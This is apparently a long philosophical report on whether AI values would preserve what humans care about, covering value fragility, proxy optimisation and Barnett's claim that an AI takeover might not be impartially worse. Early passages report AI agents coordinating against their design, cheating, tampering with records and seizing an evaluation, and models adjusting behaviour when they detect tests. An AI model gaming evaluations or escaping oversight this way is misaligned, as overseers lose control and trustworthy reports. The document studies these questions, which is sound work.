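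The researchers inferred the rate at which GPT-4o would exchange ten Americans for one Japanese person from curves fitted to many separate choices, without asking it about that trade directly. Forcing a model to choose also produces a ranking where it might have called the outcomes equal if given the option. The finding is still awkward for Hanson. Someone can be courteous to every customer and have unfair views about whose life matters, and conversations about recipes and spreadsheets will not reveal them. Neither study gave people the same test, which would be needed to show that models are kinder than most people.

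Christiano argues in his lectures that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, according to a summary by 80,000 Hours, which republished the lectures. His main example was an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents on computer security. Fakti.bg reports that around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had designed them to work in isolation. About 700 joined in actions against Hugging Face, an outside platform. Infobae reports that the agents cheated to get a good result and tampered with records. Mowshowitz writes that they had full control over the evaluation process by the end. Christiano interprets the episode as following almost the same course as an attempted takeover, except that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition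 to take over completely.

Hanson has described such episodes as a few AIs going wild like teenage joy-riders. The comparison understates how well the agents coordinated. The incident shows that many copies of a system can pursue a result together by means that their developers had tried to prevent. But Hanson is right that an incident in a hacking test is weak evidence of how often AI systems misbehave in ordinary work. It also does not show that the agents were hostile to anyone.

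Both pictures can be accurate. A language model first learns from human writing, and Heylighen plausibly argues that it picks up human values along the way. Feedback from people then makes it more polite. Training on long tasks rewards results, and from that a system could learn to behave well in conversation but cheat when a score is at stake. The important question for the future is which habit grows as systems improve. Christiano, who helped invent training on human feedback, told BetaKit and other media that it was extremely difficult to scale and would probably break down at some point. Human approval is a weaker guide when people cannot tell whether the work is good.

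Measurements of present systems do not settle that question. According to Gibbs, Christiano said in his final lecture that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for. A good result may therefore mean that a system has good values, or only that it recognised the test. Researchers can reduce this problem by studying ordinary use, as Anthropic did. But ordinary users do not give an AI a realistic chance to seize power, and a system may behave well only while people can switch it off.

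Later systems will also be trained differently. Conitzer cites an experiment by Zheng-Xin Yong and Stephen Bach in which harmless training in mathematics or coding weakened the safety behaviour of several models. A model asked for a way to steal credit card data might reason that the request came from a security professional and then help. If harmless training can have this effect, a survey of one model's values is weak evidence about its successor's. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how relevant the niceness of current AI systems is, which Patel named as one of the important cruxes between them. Conitzer asks whether researchers move too easily between today's language models and theories of superintelligence. His question applies both to pessimists who extrapolate from one hacking incident and to optimists who extrapolate from pleasant conversations.

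Conitzer also imagines humans who have been aligned with ants. They build bridges for the colony and risk their lives to kill an anteater. They would pass any test of loyalty at this stage. Then the ants begin to die in large numbers for no obvious reason, and the humans do not know whether they should respond. Untroubled, they keep supporting the remaining ants and do their tasks well while the colonies collapse.

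## Why a slightly wrong set of values might lose nearly everything

In Conitzer's example, humans do almost everything the ants could want, but the colonies still die. Fragility of value is the claim that a powerful agent with values only slightly different from ours could similarly create a future with almost nothing we care about. If the claim is true, even AI systems with roughly human values could fail the preservation criterion, while a wide range of systems might meet it if the claim is false.

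### A mind without boredom

The best-known statement of the claim is Yudkowsky's blog post *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argued that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail.

His main example is a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. Suppose it cares about beauty, love and discovery as people do, and one day it finds the best possible afternoon. It sees nothing wrong with repetition, so it has no reason to try anything else, and it replays that afternoon everywhere it can reach until the end of time. Each copy might be wonderful, but most people would think the result as a whole was a terrible waste.

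Yudkowsky imagines two other minds, each missing one thing. The first has all the feelings that people enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. The second values everything people value except conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky was not sure that this second mind is possible. He thought that there is more than one human value whose loss alone would ruin the future, but not that every human value is indispensable.

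*Complexity of Value*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, calls human values complex if a few simple rules can't sum them up, and fragile if losing even a small part of the rules could lead to results that most people would find unacceptable. The entry compares fragility to dialling a phone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right does not reach a person who is 90% similar to your friend. But something can be complex without being fragile. A photograph contains far more information than a phone number, yet it looks almost the same with one pixel changed. Yudkowsky's argument depends on human values being more like the phone number than the photograph.

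Even a superintelligent mind without boredom would have no reason to start wanting novelty, because it is not mistaken about any fact. It can judge a change to its goals only by the goals it already has, so it would reject a craving that interrupted the experience it likes best.

Another objection is that boredom is useful, so any capable mind would have it. Yudkowsky discussed boredom again in a 2011 conference paper, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter argued that efficient agents do show boredom when they explore unfamiliar territory. Another asked whether this was like saying that such agents feel hunger if they need to eat. A prospecting robot, for example, has to try new sites, but it can stop once further searching is unlikely to find a better one. People want some novelty for its own sake, even when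 last year's holiday was the best one available. The usefulness of exploring doesn't explain why a mind would keep doing it after finding what it wanted.

Yudkowsky says he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he could not begin to understand, though his claim can sound like a prejudice against anything that isn't human. He argues that wanting such a galaxy is itself a human value, and that a mind that didn't want one would not create it by accident. *Losing the Future*, a page on the website of his book with Soares, applies the same reasoning to happiness and consciousness, arguing that the main reason to expect any particular feature in the distant future is that something wants it there. It puts the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at significantly less than 50%, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences lower still. These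 numbers, which the page calls made up, rest on a guess that consciousness is not needed for efficient thinking.

These examples show that one missing value can matter a great deal, but they rely heavily on intuition. Someone who judges the future by its total happiness might consider the endlessly repeated afternoon close to perfect. Whether almost everything is lost depends on how the remaining goods combine with the missing one, and a mathematical model can describe that relationship more precisely.

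### What the proxy theorem proves

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a human who cares about several attributes of the world, such as comfort, freedom and friendship. More of any attribute is better, but all of them draw on the same limited resources. The human can change the world only through an AI. The AI gets a proxy, a stand-in goal that includes some of the attributes but omits at least one. It then raises its score on the proxy as far as the resources allow.

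The AI's goal gives it no direct reason to lower the omitted attributes, but it will use them up to raise its score. Suppose it settled on a final state with one of them still above its minimum. Lowering that attribute a little would free some resources, which the AI could use to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This would increase its score, so the state would not be final. If the AI settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must therefore be at its minimum.

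Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum may do little harm if that minimum is tolerable. The main theorem gives a condition under which the harm has no limit. Utility is the model's measure of how good the world is for the human. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the possible states at least that good stay within bounds, so a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. If this holds, optimising an incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility as low as one likes, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is also necessary. If it fails, an AI could pursue some incomplete proxy forever while utility kept returning to a fixed level.

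The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that the increase uses. Their theorem applies if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, and each extra unit always uses at least some minimum amount of resources. The AI then keeps increasing attributes that people already have plenty of, using resources taken from attributes they are running short of.

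Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. They include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because these are easier to measure. As the system optimises the proxy, total utility at first rises, then levels off and falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

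Utility in this example is the sum of the four attributes. Their squares may add up to at most 100, so each further unit of an attribute uses up more of that limit than the last. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the system gives everything to two attributes and nothing to the others, those two reach about 7.07 each, for a total of about 14.1. This 29% loss is serious but far from losing nearly everything. The theorem's unlimited loss requires omitted attributes that can fall without limit, or at least to a point that people would find disastrous.

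The paper also examines two remedies. The first is for the AI to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in the proxy would then be a real gain, but it is hard to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. The second is to let people revise the proxy as they see its effects. In the model, this guarantees improvement for as long as people care more about the attributes in the proxy than about the rest, provided that the AI wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with human reactions and does not interfere with the revisions. Without the assumption that the AI wastes nothing, the only safe policy is to switch it off at once. This supports the earlier argument for human control during a period of uncertainty.

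### Whether one good can replace another

A small example shows that the loss from slightly wrong values depends heavily on how goods combine. Suppose people have ten units of resources to divide between comfort, x, and freedom, y, and an AI is told only to increase comfort. It will move resources from freedom to comfort for as long as it can. The table gives the utility U at three stages, under three assumptions about what people value.

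| Comfort and freedom | U = ln x + ln y | U = √x + √y | U = x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 3.22 | 4.47 | 10 |
| 9 and 1 | 2.20 | 4.00 | 10 |
| 9.99 and 0.01 | −2.30 | 3.26 | 10 |

With logarithms (ln), each tenfold cut in freedom lowers utility by 2.30, however little freedom is left. Cutting freedom from 0.01 to 0.001 would lower utility by another 2.30, and greater comfort would add back less than 0.001. The important result is that utility keeps falling without limit as freedom vanishes, because comfort cannot make up for the loss. The minus sign has no special meaning, since the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

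With plain addition, nothing is lost, because a unit of comfort fully replaces a unit of freedom. An AI that gives freedom no value does as well as one that understands human values perfectly. With the square roots, the loss is in between. They also have diminishing returns, but people would keep about 71% of the original utility even if freedom disappeared.

So fragility depends largely on whether goods can replace one another. More jazz can probably make up for less chamber music, at least for most listeners, but someone with no water gains nothing from a second dinner. The mind without boredom is frightening to the extent that variety is more like water than like jazz, so that other goods lose their value without it.

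The example also shows that "slightly wrong" can mean different things. An AI that left out freedom entirely would ruin the logarithmic world. An AI that valued both goods logarithmically, but gave comfort 60% of the weight and freedom 40% when people weigh them equally, would choose 6 units of comfort and 4 of freedom. Utility would be 3.18 instead of 3.22, a difference hardly anyone would notice. But an AI that added up the two goods with weights of 51% and 49% would put all ten units into comfort and none into freedom. So a small error in the weights is harmless only if the AI also treats too little of either good as a problem.

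### Why near-best futures may be rare

Each of Yudkowsky's minds lacks some part of human values. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (2025) argue that a future could also lose most of its possible value while humans remained in charge and got most of what they wanted. They use "eutopia" for a future at least 90% as good as the best that humanity could feasibly reach, and "mostly-great" for one at least 50% as good. They define the best feasible future as one so good that only one in 10,000 possible futures would match it, and they assign zero value to extinction with no worthwhile successor.

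They measure value by comparing gambles. A future is worth less than half of the best one if a coin toss between the best future and extinction would be better. On this measure, their thesis is surprising because it implies that we should prefer such a coin toss to many futures that seem wonderful.

Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time. They are very happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals suffer very little. Whether this is a mostly-great future depends on how the value of the future adds up.

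The value of the future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Multiplying ranks the three splits in the same order as the logarithmic column of the table, since ln x + ln y = ln(xy). The products are 25, 9 and about 0.1, so the last split has only 0.4% of the value of the first. With more factors, there are more ways to fail. If a society scores 0.9 out of 1 on each of five factors, the product is 0.59. If one score drops to 0.1, the average is still 0.74, but the product falls to 0.07.

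In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this by modeling a future's value as the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth 0.034, and one in the top thousandth is worth about 0.48. Most futures would be far worse than the best, even though nobody tried to make them bad.

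The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. A society that takes freedom seriously is probably more likely to take fairness seriously too. If all five factors always had the same score, the average value would be one sixth, more than five times the average under independence. Real factors presumably lie somewhere between these cases. The model shows how a few ordinary failures can multiply, but it can't be used to determine how many factors there are or how they are related.

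Another view is that value is linear in resources, so that twice as many equally good lives are twice as good. Common-sense utopia does very badly on this view because it is small. A civilisation from Earth could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect the best uses of resources to be far better than nearly all the others, just as a few books sell far more copies than the rest. A mostly-great future would then have to use most of the available resources in almost exactly the right way.

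In the last column of the table, adding up goods made the future perfectly safe because a unit of comfort was worth exactly as much as a unit of freedom. If utility were x + 1,000y instead, the goods could still replace each other, but it would take 1,000 units of x to make up for one lost unit of y. An AI that put all ten units into x would achieve a utility of 10 out of a possible 10,000. A linear view therefore makes the future robust only if the goods an AI happens to produce are about as valuable, for the resources they use, as the goods it neglects.

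Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most views on which value has an upper limit are still demanding, although such views seem more forgiving because a civilisation could approach the limit without filling every galaxy. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of other civilisations, humanity's contribution is a tiny part of the total. A curve looks almost straight over a tiny stretch, so the view behaves like a linear one in practice.

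The limit could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. It then matters how the view treats bad things. Suppose it scores goods and bads separately, each with its own limit, and one solar system of happy lives gets halfway to the limit for goods. By symmetry, one solar system of miserable lives gets halfway to the limit for bads. If a civilisation spread across every reachable star devoted just one part in 10^22 of its resources to bad ends, it would contain that much misery and would not be mostly-great.

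Near-best futures become common if the view first subtracts bads from goods and then applies a fairly low limit to the result. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is odd, because a tiny addition can then determine whether a huge and terrible world counts as mostly-great. A future with a million galaxies of bad things and a million galaxies of equally weighty good things would be worth no more than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make that future mostly-great.

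These arguments count against the view that abundance and freedom are nearly enough. But the linear view also has an awkward implication, as Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge. It ranks a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Many people will be more confident that this ranking is wrong than that any theory of value is right. They could reasonably accept a view with other odd implications to avoid this one.

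If we are unsure which view is correct, the choice of plan can depend on how we weigh the views against each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious plan, with a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and small, equal chances of eutopia and extinction, with a bold plan that has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Some ways of weighing the views strongly favour the cautious plan, while another strongly favours the bold one. They draw no firm conclusion about which method is best.

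### The threat to futures run by humans

This could happen even without misaligned AI, if people made all the decisions but got an important factor wrong. They might own digital minds as they now own software, even though those minds could suffer. Or they might fill the galaxy with blissful beings that never learn anything or make a friend, which would be a mistake if knowledge and friendship matter too. If only conscious experience matters, a society devoted to art and achievement could be making the opposite mistake.

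People can do great wrongs with a clear conscience, as the example of the values of 1500 showed. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this has been normal since the invention of farming, and that the wrongs were often not obvious even to the victims. According to many moral views held today, a catastrophe is also under way now, though these views differ on whether it is factory farming, abortion, poverty or the decline of religion. Future people could be equally unaware of their own errors.

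Still, missing most of the possible value is different from value extermination. If value has no upper limit, common-sense utopia might score only 0.0001, but it would contain a hundred billion happy people whose values shaped everything around them. Yudkowsky predicts a future with almost nothing of value, whereas Moorhouse and MacAskill predict that a typical future will be worth much less than the best one, though it could still be very good. A future run by humans could therefore meet the preservation criterion even if Moorhouse and MacAskill would say it wasted most of the possible value.

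They also do not conclude that eutopia is unlikely. A small target is hard to hit by chance, but people might aim for it. The next essay in MacAskill's series *Better Futures* (2025) considers whether people would agree on what eutopia is, or make deals that got most of them there.

### How much an imperfect match could save

An AI could partly share our values in two ways. It might hold nine of ten human values and use everything it controls to pursue those nine, or it might have its own goals but leave a tenth of its resources to people, to use according to all ten values. Yudkowsky's examples are about the first kind of AI, whose future could be worthless if the missing value is as essential as water is to survival. The second kind would allow a smaller but complete human future. That future is worth up to a tenth of the maximum if value grows linearly with resources, and may be worth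 nearly all of it if value has a low upper limit.

Even a very small amount of concern for people could save a great deal if it is concern for what they actually want. Dividing power among several AI systems would not guarantee a good outcome. If one system's goal is to make paperclips and another's is to make staples, they may divide the stars peacefully and leave nothing that people would value.

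Many human values may also be easy to satisfy. Friendship, music and good conversation need few resources, and most people don't feel that their lives lack anything because the Andromeda galaxy is empty. If so, a future where people control only the solar system might contain most of what matters. People who care mainly about preventing suffering would have even less to fear from an AI that fills the universe with paperclips, as long as the paperclips can't suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill would answer that small ambitions may just reflect a failure to imagine how good a larger future could be. But the preservation criterion concerns what people value, and they may not have to adopt larger ambitions because of a theory they don't hold.

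An AI's goals could also be modest. An AI that wants to make at least one paperclip can finish quickly and doesn't need the resources of other stars, whereas one that wants to make as many as possible has no reason to stop. The argument for fragility is strongest for agents that always have a use for more resources. Nobody knows whether advanced AI systems will be like that.

Another reply is that today's language models learn values from human writing, where boredom, sympathy and the love of truth appear throughout without anyone having to list them. Yudkowsky's examples are like a list with one item missing, a mistake a programmer might make when writing out human values by hand. A language model's errors may be more like the slightly wrong weights of 60% and 40%, which do almost no harm, than like the complete omission of a value.

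This is a good reason to doubt that the mind without boredom is a typical case. It is a weaker reason for confidence, because a system can know about a value without acting on it, just as a historian can explain why men fought duels without wishing to fight one. Later training on scores also brings back the proxy problem that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed, since a score leaves out whatever nobody measured. *Losing the Future* adds that no known law of training ensures that a system will become caring and want to stay that way, though it accepts that this might happen.

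Tests of present AI systems could also miss small errors in their values, because these errors may show up only under strong pressure. An assistant with a slightly distorted idea of helpfulness would write much the same emails as one with the correct idea. But if it could redesign society, it might conclude that the most reliable way to help people was to change them so that they wanted simpler things.

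## Whether a future run on AI values would be worse by an impartial standard

So far, this report has measured loss by what people care about. An impartial observer might see little wrong even with the endlessly repeated afternoon, as long as it was enjoyable. If a world run on AI values would do about as well by an impartial standard as one run on human values, the preservation criterion would look like loyalty to our own side, and its supporters would have to defend it on those grounds.

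### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded an AI start-up, thinks that a world run on AI values might do just as well. He has argued this in several online essays opposing a common argument for delaying advanced AI. According to that argument, a catastrophe that ended civilisation would destroy nearly all the value the future could have had, so even a small cut in its probability matters more than getting new technology a few decades sooner. On this view, delay is worthwhile because it gives researchers time to make AI safer.

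His reply has five steps.

1. An asteroid that killed everyone would end civilisation, because nobody would be left to carry it on.
2. An AI takeover that killed everyone would not end civilisation. The AI systems would carry on building, inventing and perhaps settling other stars.
3. Those AI systems could well be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter morally for their own sake, and many of their preferences would be satisfied.
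4. A total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the total well-being in them, does not care whose well-being it is or what the minds are made of.
5. A total utilitarian therefore has no evident reason to prefer the human future to the AI one.

Suppose the human future is worth 1,000 units of well-being. The asteroid destroys all 1,000. The takeover loses 100 if an AI civilisation would be worth 900, and 990 if it would be worth 10. The usual case for delay depends on an estimate of the AI civilisation's value, which Barnett says its supporters rarely offer. He suspects they rely on an unstated preference for the human species as a category, which he calls speciesist.

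Barnett also compares an AI takeover to the ordinary succession of generations. Everyone who was alive in 1850 has died, and many of their values died with them, yet nobody calls this an existential catastrophe. He calls the people alive today "shumanity" and points out that they will disappear whatever happens. His critics answer that parents and children share not only a species but also genes, a language and years of daily contact, so most of what parents care about usually survives in their children. The critics would also be horrified by a generation of human children who suddenly cared about nothing their parents had cared about. Barnett replies that real AI systems won't be strangers either, since people will train them on human writing.

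As a test, Barnett suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in any argument that AI would make the future worse. "The future will be worse under AI, because AI will not share North American values" sounds like chauvinism, and he thinks the original argument should too.

The test works well on arguments that offer no reason beyond the label. It works less well on arguments that name the values at stake. A future without kindness, curiosity or any concern about suffering would be bad, and pointing out that North Americans happen to like those things does not rebut that. The substitution also replaces what may be a large difference with a small one. If Brazilians ran the future, North Americans would lose some customs but keep nearly everything else they care about, because Brazilians also love their children, tell jokes and mind being lied to. We cannot learn from the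 test whether AI systems would be like the Brazilians in this respect or like the mind without boredom.

In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, Barnett calls the death of every human being a "devastating tragedy" and says he does not want anyone to be forcibly replaced. He denies only that human extinction would destroy all the value of the future. He thinks aligning AI with human preferences is clearly worthwhile for people alive today, even if it is roughly neutral for a total utilitarian. He also accepts that someone could make a proper utilitarian case for delay, for example by arguing that AI systems would lack consciousness or would cause immense suffering.

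One commenter thought it reasonable to care about harm to humanlike AI systems and to weigh the benefits of AI for living people against its risks, but objected that Barnett sometimes seemed to imply that extinction might be fine if it led to more well-being. The commenter considered this view evil, and Barnett says he does not hold it. Total utilitarianism does seem to imply it, however, if the AI future would contain enough extra well-being to outweigh the deaths, and the commenter took that as a reason to reject the theory. Philosophers have also defended giving our own values extra weight. But many people who fear an AI takeover accept an impartial standard and think Barnett is wrong about what follows from it.

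### Whether AI systems would be conscious

For utilitarians who think that only experiences matter, an AI civilisation without consciousness would be worth no more than an empty planet. Barnett finds it hard to believe that AI systems at least as complex as a human brain would lack consciousness. He leans towards functionalism, the view that whether a system has a mind depends on what its parts do, not on what they are made of.

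He also appeals to evolution. Many people think that octopuses are conscious, yet the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness has arisen separately in such different brains, it is probably not a rare accident. Several leading theories explain consciousness by how a mind handles information. For example, global workspace theory holds that a perception becomes conscious when many parts of the mind can use it at once. A computer could presumably be built that way. Some philosophers add an argument in the spirit of Copernicus, who denied that the Earth has a special place in the universe. If complex and capable beings have arisen many times from many different materials, it would be strange for only those made of our material to be conscious.

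These arguments make conscious AI a serious possibility, but they do not show that any particular AI would be conscious. Octopuses and humans both descend from animals that had to find food and avoid injury, and consciousness may have evolved because it helped solve problems that an AI does not have. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a superintelligence would not necessarily be conscious in the ways that matter. Even if the first AI systems in control were conscious, they might replace themselves with more efficient systems that were not.

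Barnett's best reply is that a utilitarian needs to know whether AI systems that took over would be less conscious than AI systems that served people. Both would have had similar training. If humans stayed in control, companies would probably choose between conscious and unconscious AI workers based on cost, and an AI civilisation might do the same. He therefore sees little reason to expect more machine consciousness under human control.

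Still, this doubt counts more against the AI future. If no computer can be conscious, a world without humans or animals contains no well-being, while a world with humans contains at least theirs. If computers can be conscious, the two worlds may be equally good. A strict total utilitarian might consider the human future's advantage small, because if conscious machines are possible, there could be so many of them that nearly all the well-being we can expect lies in that case, where Barnett thinks the two futures are about equal.

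Some utilitarians count satisfied preferences instead of pleasant experiences, and for them an AI might matter even if it felt nothing. But it is not obvious which preferences should count. One of Barnett's critics asked whether a thermostat or a plant that grows towards the light has preferences. Barnett expects advanced AI systems to have much more complex preferences than either, since companies have strong economic reasons to build AI that acts like a person. The critic doubted that acting like an agent is enough to have preferences that matter morally.

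Consciousness could also make an AI future worse than an empty one. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and a superintelligence might build worker minds that feel pain if that were the most efficient way to make them work. Humans evolved empathy among other humans whose cooperation they needed. A single AI with no equals would have no such need, so it could create huge numbers of suffering minds without caring. Clever minds may not need pain to motivate them, since people can work hard without it, but fear and stress might still be useful.

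Human control does not guarantee against this. People already raise animals in factory farms, and an AI that cared only about humans could ignore the suffering of every other mind. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if we create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both unaligned AI that threatens humanity and the mistreatment of AI. If Barnett is right that AI systems will be moral patients, a future of obedient machines might contain a great wrong even if it meets the preservation criterion.

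An impartial standard could even favour AI systems over people. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) point out in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* that if moral standing depends mainly on consciousness, the interests of near-future AI systems might outweigh human interests, individually or in total. An impartial case for human control therefore needs to rest on more than the fact that humans are conscious.

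### Moral patients and good successors

In 2018 Christiano asked when an AI that does not share human goals would be morally valuable. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction scores 0 and a future with aligned AI scores 1, a future under a good successor must score above 0.9.

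Christiano distinguishes between being a moral patient and having preferences that are good to satisfy. An AI might feel joy whenever it made gravel, and turn a galaxy into gravel. It would be a moral patient, so torturing it would be wrong, but it would be a poor successor. Another AI might feel nothing but want living things to flourish, and fill the galaxy with flourishing creatures. It would be an excellent successor without being a moral patient. Christiano thinks an AI's preferences matter far more for the long-run future than its own experiences, because an AI in control builds what it prefers.

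This is the weakest point in Barnett's argument. His third step describes beings whose welfare counts, but total future well-being depends mainly on what those beings choose to create. One participant in the discussion of *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause* similarly argued that nothing ensures conscious beings will do good things, even for other conscious machines. Another replied that this is true of any future we might aim for, and that vast numbers of conscious, unaligned AI systems could plausibly have a wonderful future.

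Barnett could answer that the gravel-maker's joy counts too. People get satisfaction from things that look arbitrary to others, such as owning a luxury watch, and a utilitarian values that satisfaction whatever its source. Conscious paperclip makers would likewise enjoy their paperclips. But in the discussion of Barnett's essay, Christiano argued that well-being is likely to be scarce when it is only a by-product of other goals. Suppose the gravel-makers need one part in a million of their resources for minds that can plan and enjoy things, and turn the rest into gravel. A civilisation that wanted happy minds could devote half its resources to them and have 500,000 times as many.

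This reply is weaker against a utilitarian who counts satisfied preferences, because the gravel-maker may want the whole galaxy to be gravel, and that preference would be satisfied. The utilitarian then has to compare one enormous satisfied preference with many ordinary ones, and it is not clear how to do that.

Barnett's better argument is that humans are not total utilitarians either. Most people eat meat, and most would rather leave wild habitats alone than remake them to reduce the suffering of wild animals. Few want to add as many happy beings to the universe as possible. Barnett expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their new wealth on themselves and their families. A human future could therefore fall far short of the best future by utilitarian standards, and an AI future might not be much worse. Forethought, a research organisation, published a related argument in its newsletter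 about handing control to AI systems that pursue the good. Even if the result seemed alien, it would only have to be better than the default future, which is probably far from ideal.

The human future might still be better because of a small minority. Suppose that people who want to create as much well-being as they can own 1% of its resources, and that they produce 1,000 times as much well-being per unit of resources as anyone else. They would create about ten times as much as everyone else together. If none of the AI systems that took over had this aim, their future would lack the most valuable part of the human one, even if its ordinary members were just as happy as ordinary humans. These numbers are invented, but there is reason to expect something like them because, as the previous section discussed, the best uses of resources may be far better than typical ones. The same reasoning would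 favour an AI future if a few of its members cared about well-being and controlled a share of the resources. Barnett thinks this quite possible, because AI systems will pick up moral ideas from human writing, and some might become more utilitarian than most people.

Christiano described one way to create an AI that might be a good successor, though he called the plan implausible. Researchers would simulate the Earth and rerun evolution until a civilisation slightly less mature than ours appeared. The researchers would then show its members the real world and hand it over to them. Although these beings would not be aligned in Christiano's narrow sense of trying to do what their makers want, they would have evolved as we did and would face problems like ours. Christiano finds the golden rule compelling in this case, because we would hope for similar treatment if we were in the simulation.

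One reader objected that we would trust the simulated civilisation only because we expected it to share some of our values, so a good successor is just an AI with good values that nobody deliberately gave it. That seems right, and it shows that "unaligned" can mean either that an AI does not take orders from people or that it cares about nothing people care about. An AI of the first kind might love justice and music as much as we do. Much of Barnett's case is persuasive about that kind of AI, but his critics usually have the second kind in mind.

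### What AI systems would want

Soares accepts Barnett's standard. Like Yudkowsky, he would welcome a future full of strange minds, but he thinks few possible AI systems would want one.

In one of his parables, humans who have spread to the stars meet the drones of an alien ant queen. The drones say they would happily kill everyone and take their resources if the humans were less powerful. The humans are puzzled, because the queen is sentient and they assume sentient beings respect each other. The drones answer that this is a human idea. Wishing the queen well does not make her wish us well, and the same is true of an AI.

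When Soares says that AI should have good values, he means, for example, that it should want everyone to have ice cream they enjoy, including aliens whose idea of ice cream would disgust him. He thinks people often mishear this as something like a demand that AI prefer vanilla because he does.

Another of his parables is about people who expect complex goals to make an AI's future valuable. In it, a language model becomes superintelligent, burns every living thing for energy and fills galaxies with puppet shows that meet some odd standard left over from its training. The result is extremely complex, because no two puppets say the same thing. But nothing conscious performs in the shows or watches them, so this future would be worthless by Barnett's own standard.

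Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that someone who wants a universe with many kinds of minds cannot give all the power to a mind that would use it to get rid of the others. They would accept a few such minds in a diverse civilisation, with safeguards, but would not put one in charge of everything. Their conclusion resembles the paradox of tolerance, the problem of whether a tolerant society should tolerate people who would destroy it. They also reject a future fixed to the values of twenty-first-century humans, which they call dystopian, so their position is quite far from the literal version of the preservation criterion.

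An impartial person has good reason to fear a takeover if most possible AI systems would be like the puppet-maker, but companies don't pick AI systems at random from all possible ones. Barnett expects even unaligned systems to have preferences somewhat like those in their training data, with recognisable ideas about what is worth having. Christiano doubts that this makes them like our children, and wrote that comparing them to the corporations we create would be just as accurate. PepsiCo consists of people and depends on human knowledge, but it isn't obvious that an automated version would be worth much if it spread through the universe maximising something like profit.

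*Foom & Doom 2* argues that optimists infer too much from how nice current language models seem. The paper accepts this niceness as some evidence about those models, but predicts that future AI will be of a different type. Unless researchers make a conceptual breakthrough first, that type of AI would pursue its goals ruthlessly and be indifferent to whether people lived or died. If that is correct, training AI on human writing will not protect us for long.

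There is also a selection effect, because the comparison concerns AI systems that have taken over, and an AI that seized control against its makers' wishes is probably not typical. Suppose nine in ten powerful systems care about people and would never attempt a takeover, and one in ten does not care and would. Every system that tried would then be uncaring. In an online exchange about how bad a takeover would be, one participant argued that a successful takeover would itself be strong evidence that the makers had failed to give the AI good values. The other answered that people also hide their motives to get power, so AI need not be worse.

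How much this matters depends on what a takeover would look like. Barnett considers a sudden seizure of power unlikely. He expects unaligned AI systems to join society much as immigrants do, by winning legal rights, finding work and trading with people. Many AI systems with different aims would then share the world with humans, and kind systems would have as much chance to gain influence as ruthless ones. This future is far more attractive than the one with the puppet shows, but humans live on in it and keep property and some influence, so it does little to show that a future without them would be as good.

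### Whether ignorance makes the two futures equal

When Barnett published his case against delay, one reader objected that the burden of proof was on him. The reader argued that the claim that an AI civilisation would have as much moral value as a human one is very strong, and that calling people speciesist for doubting it does not support it. Barnett answered that an AI civilisation might be much better or much worse than ours, and that since nobody has good evidence about which, we should suspend judgement and not assume that the human future is better.

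He is right that anyone who ranks one future above the other needs a reason. But suspending judgement is different from treating the futures as equal, and exact equality would be a coincidence. We have thousands of years of evidence about humans. They are conscious, some of them care about strangers and animals, and they have also done terrible things. We have only indirect evidence about AI civilisations, from training methods, the behaviour of present systems and guesses about how later ones will differ. Someone with no loyalty to the human species could weigh this evidence and reasonably expect AI to do worse than humans, or better.

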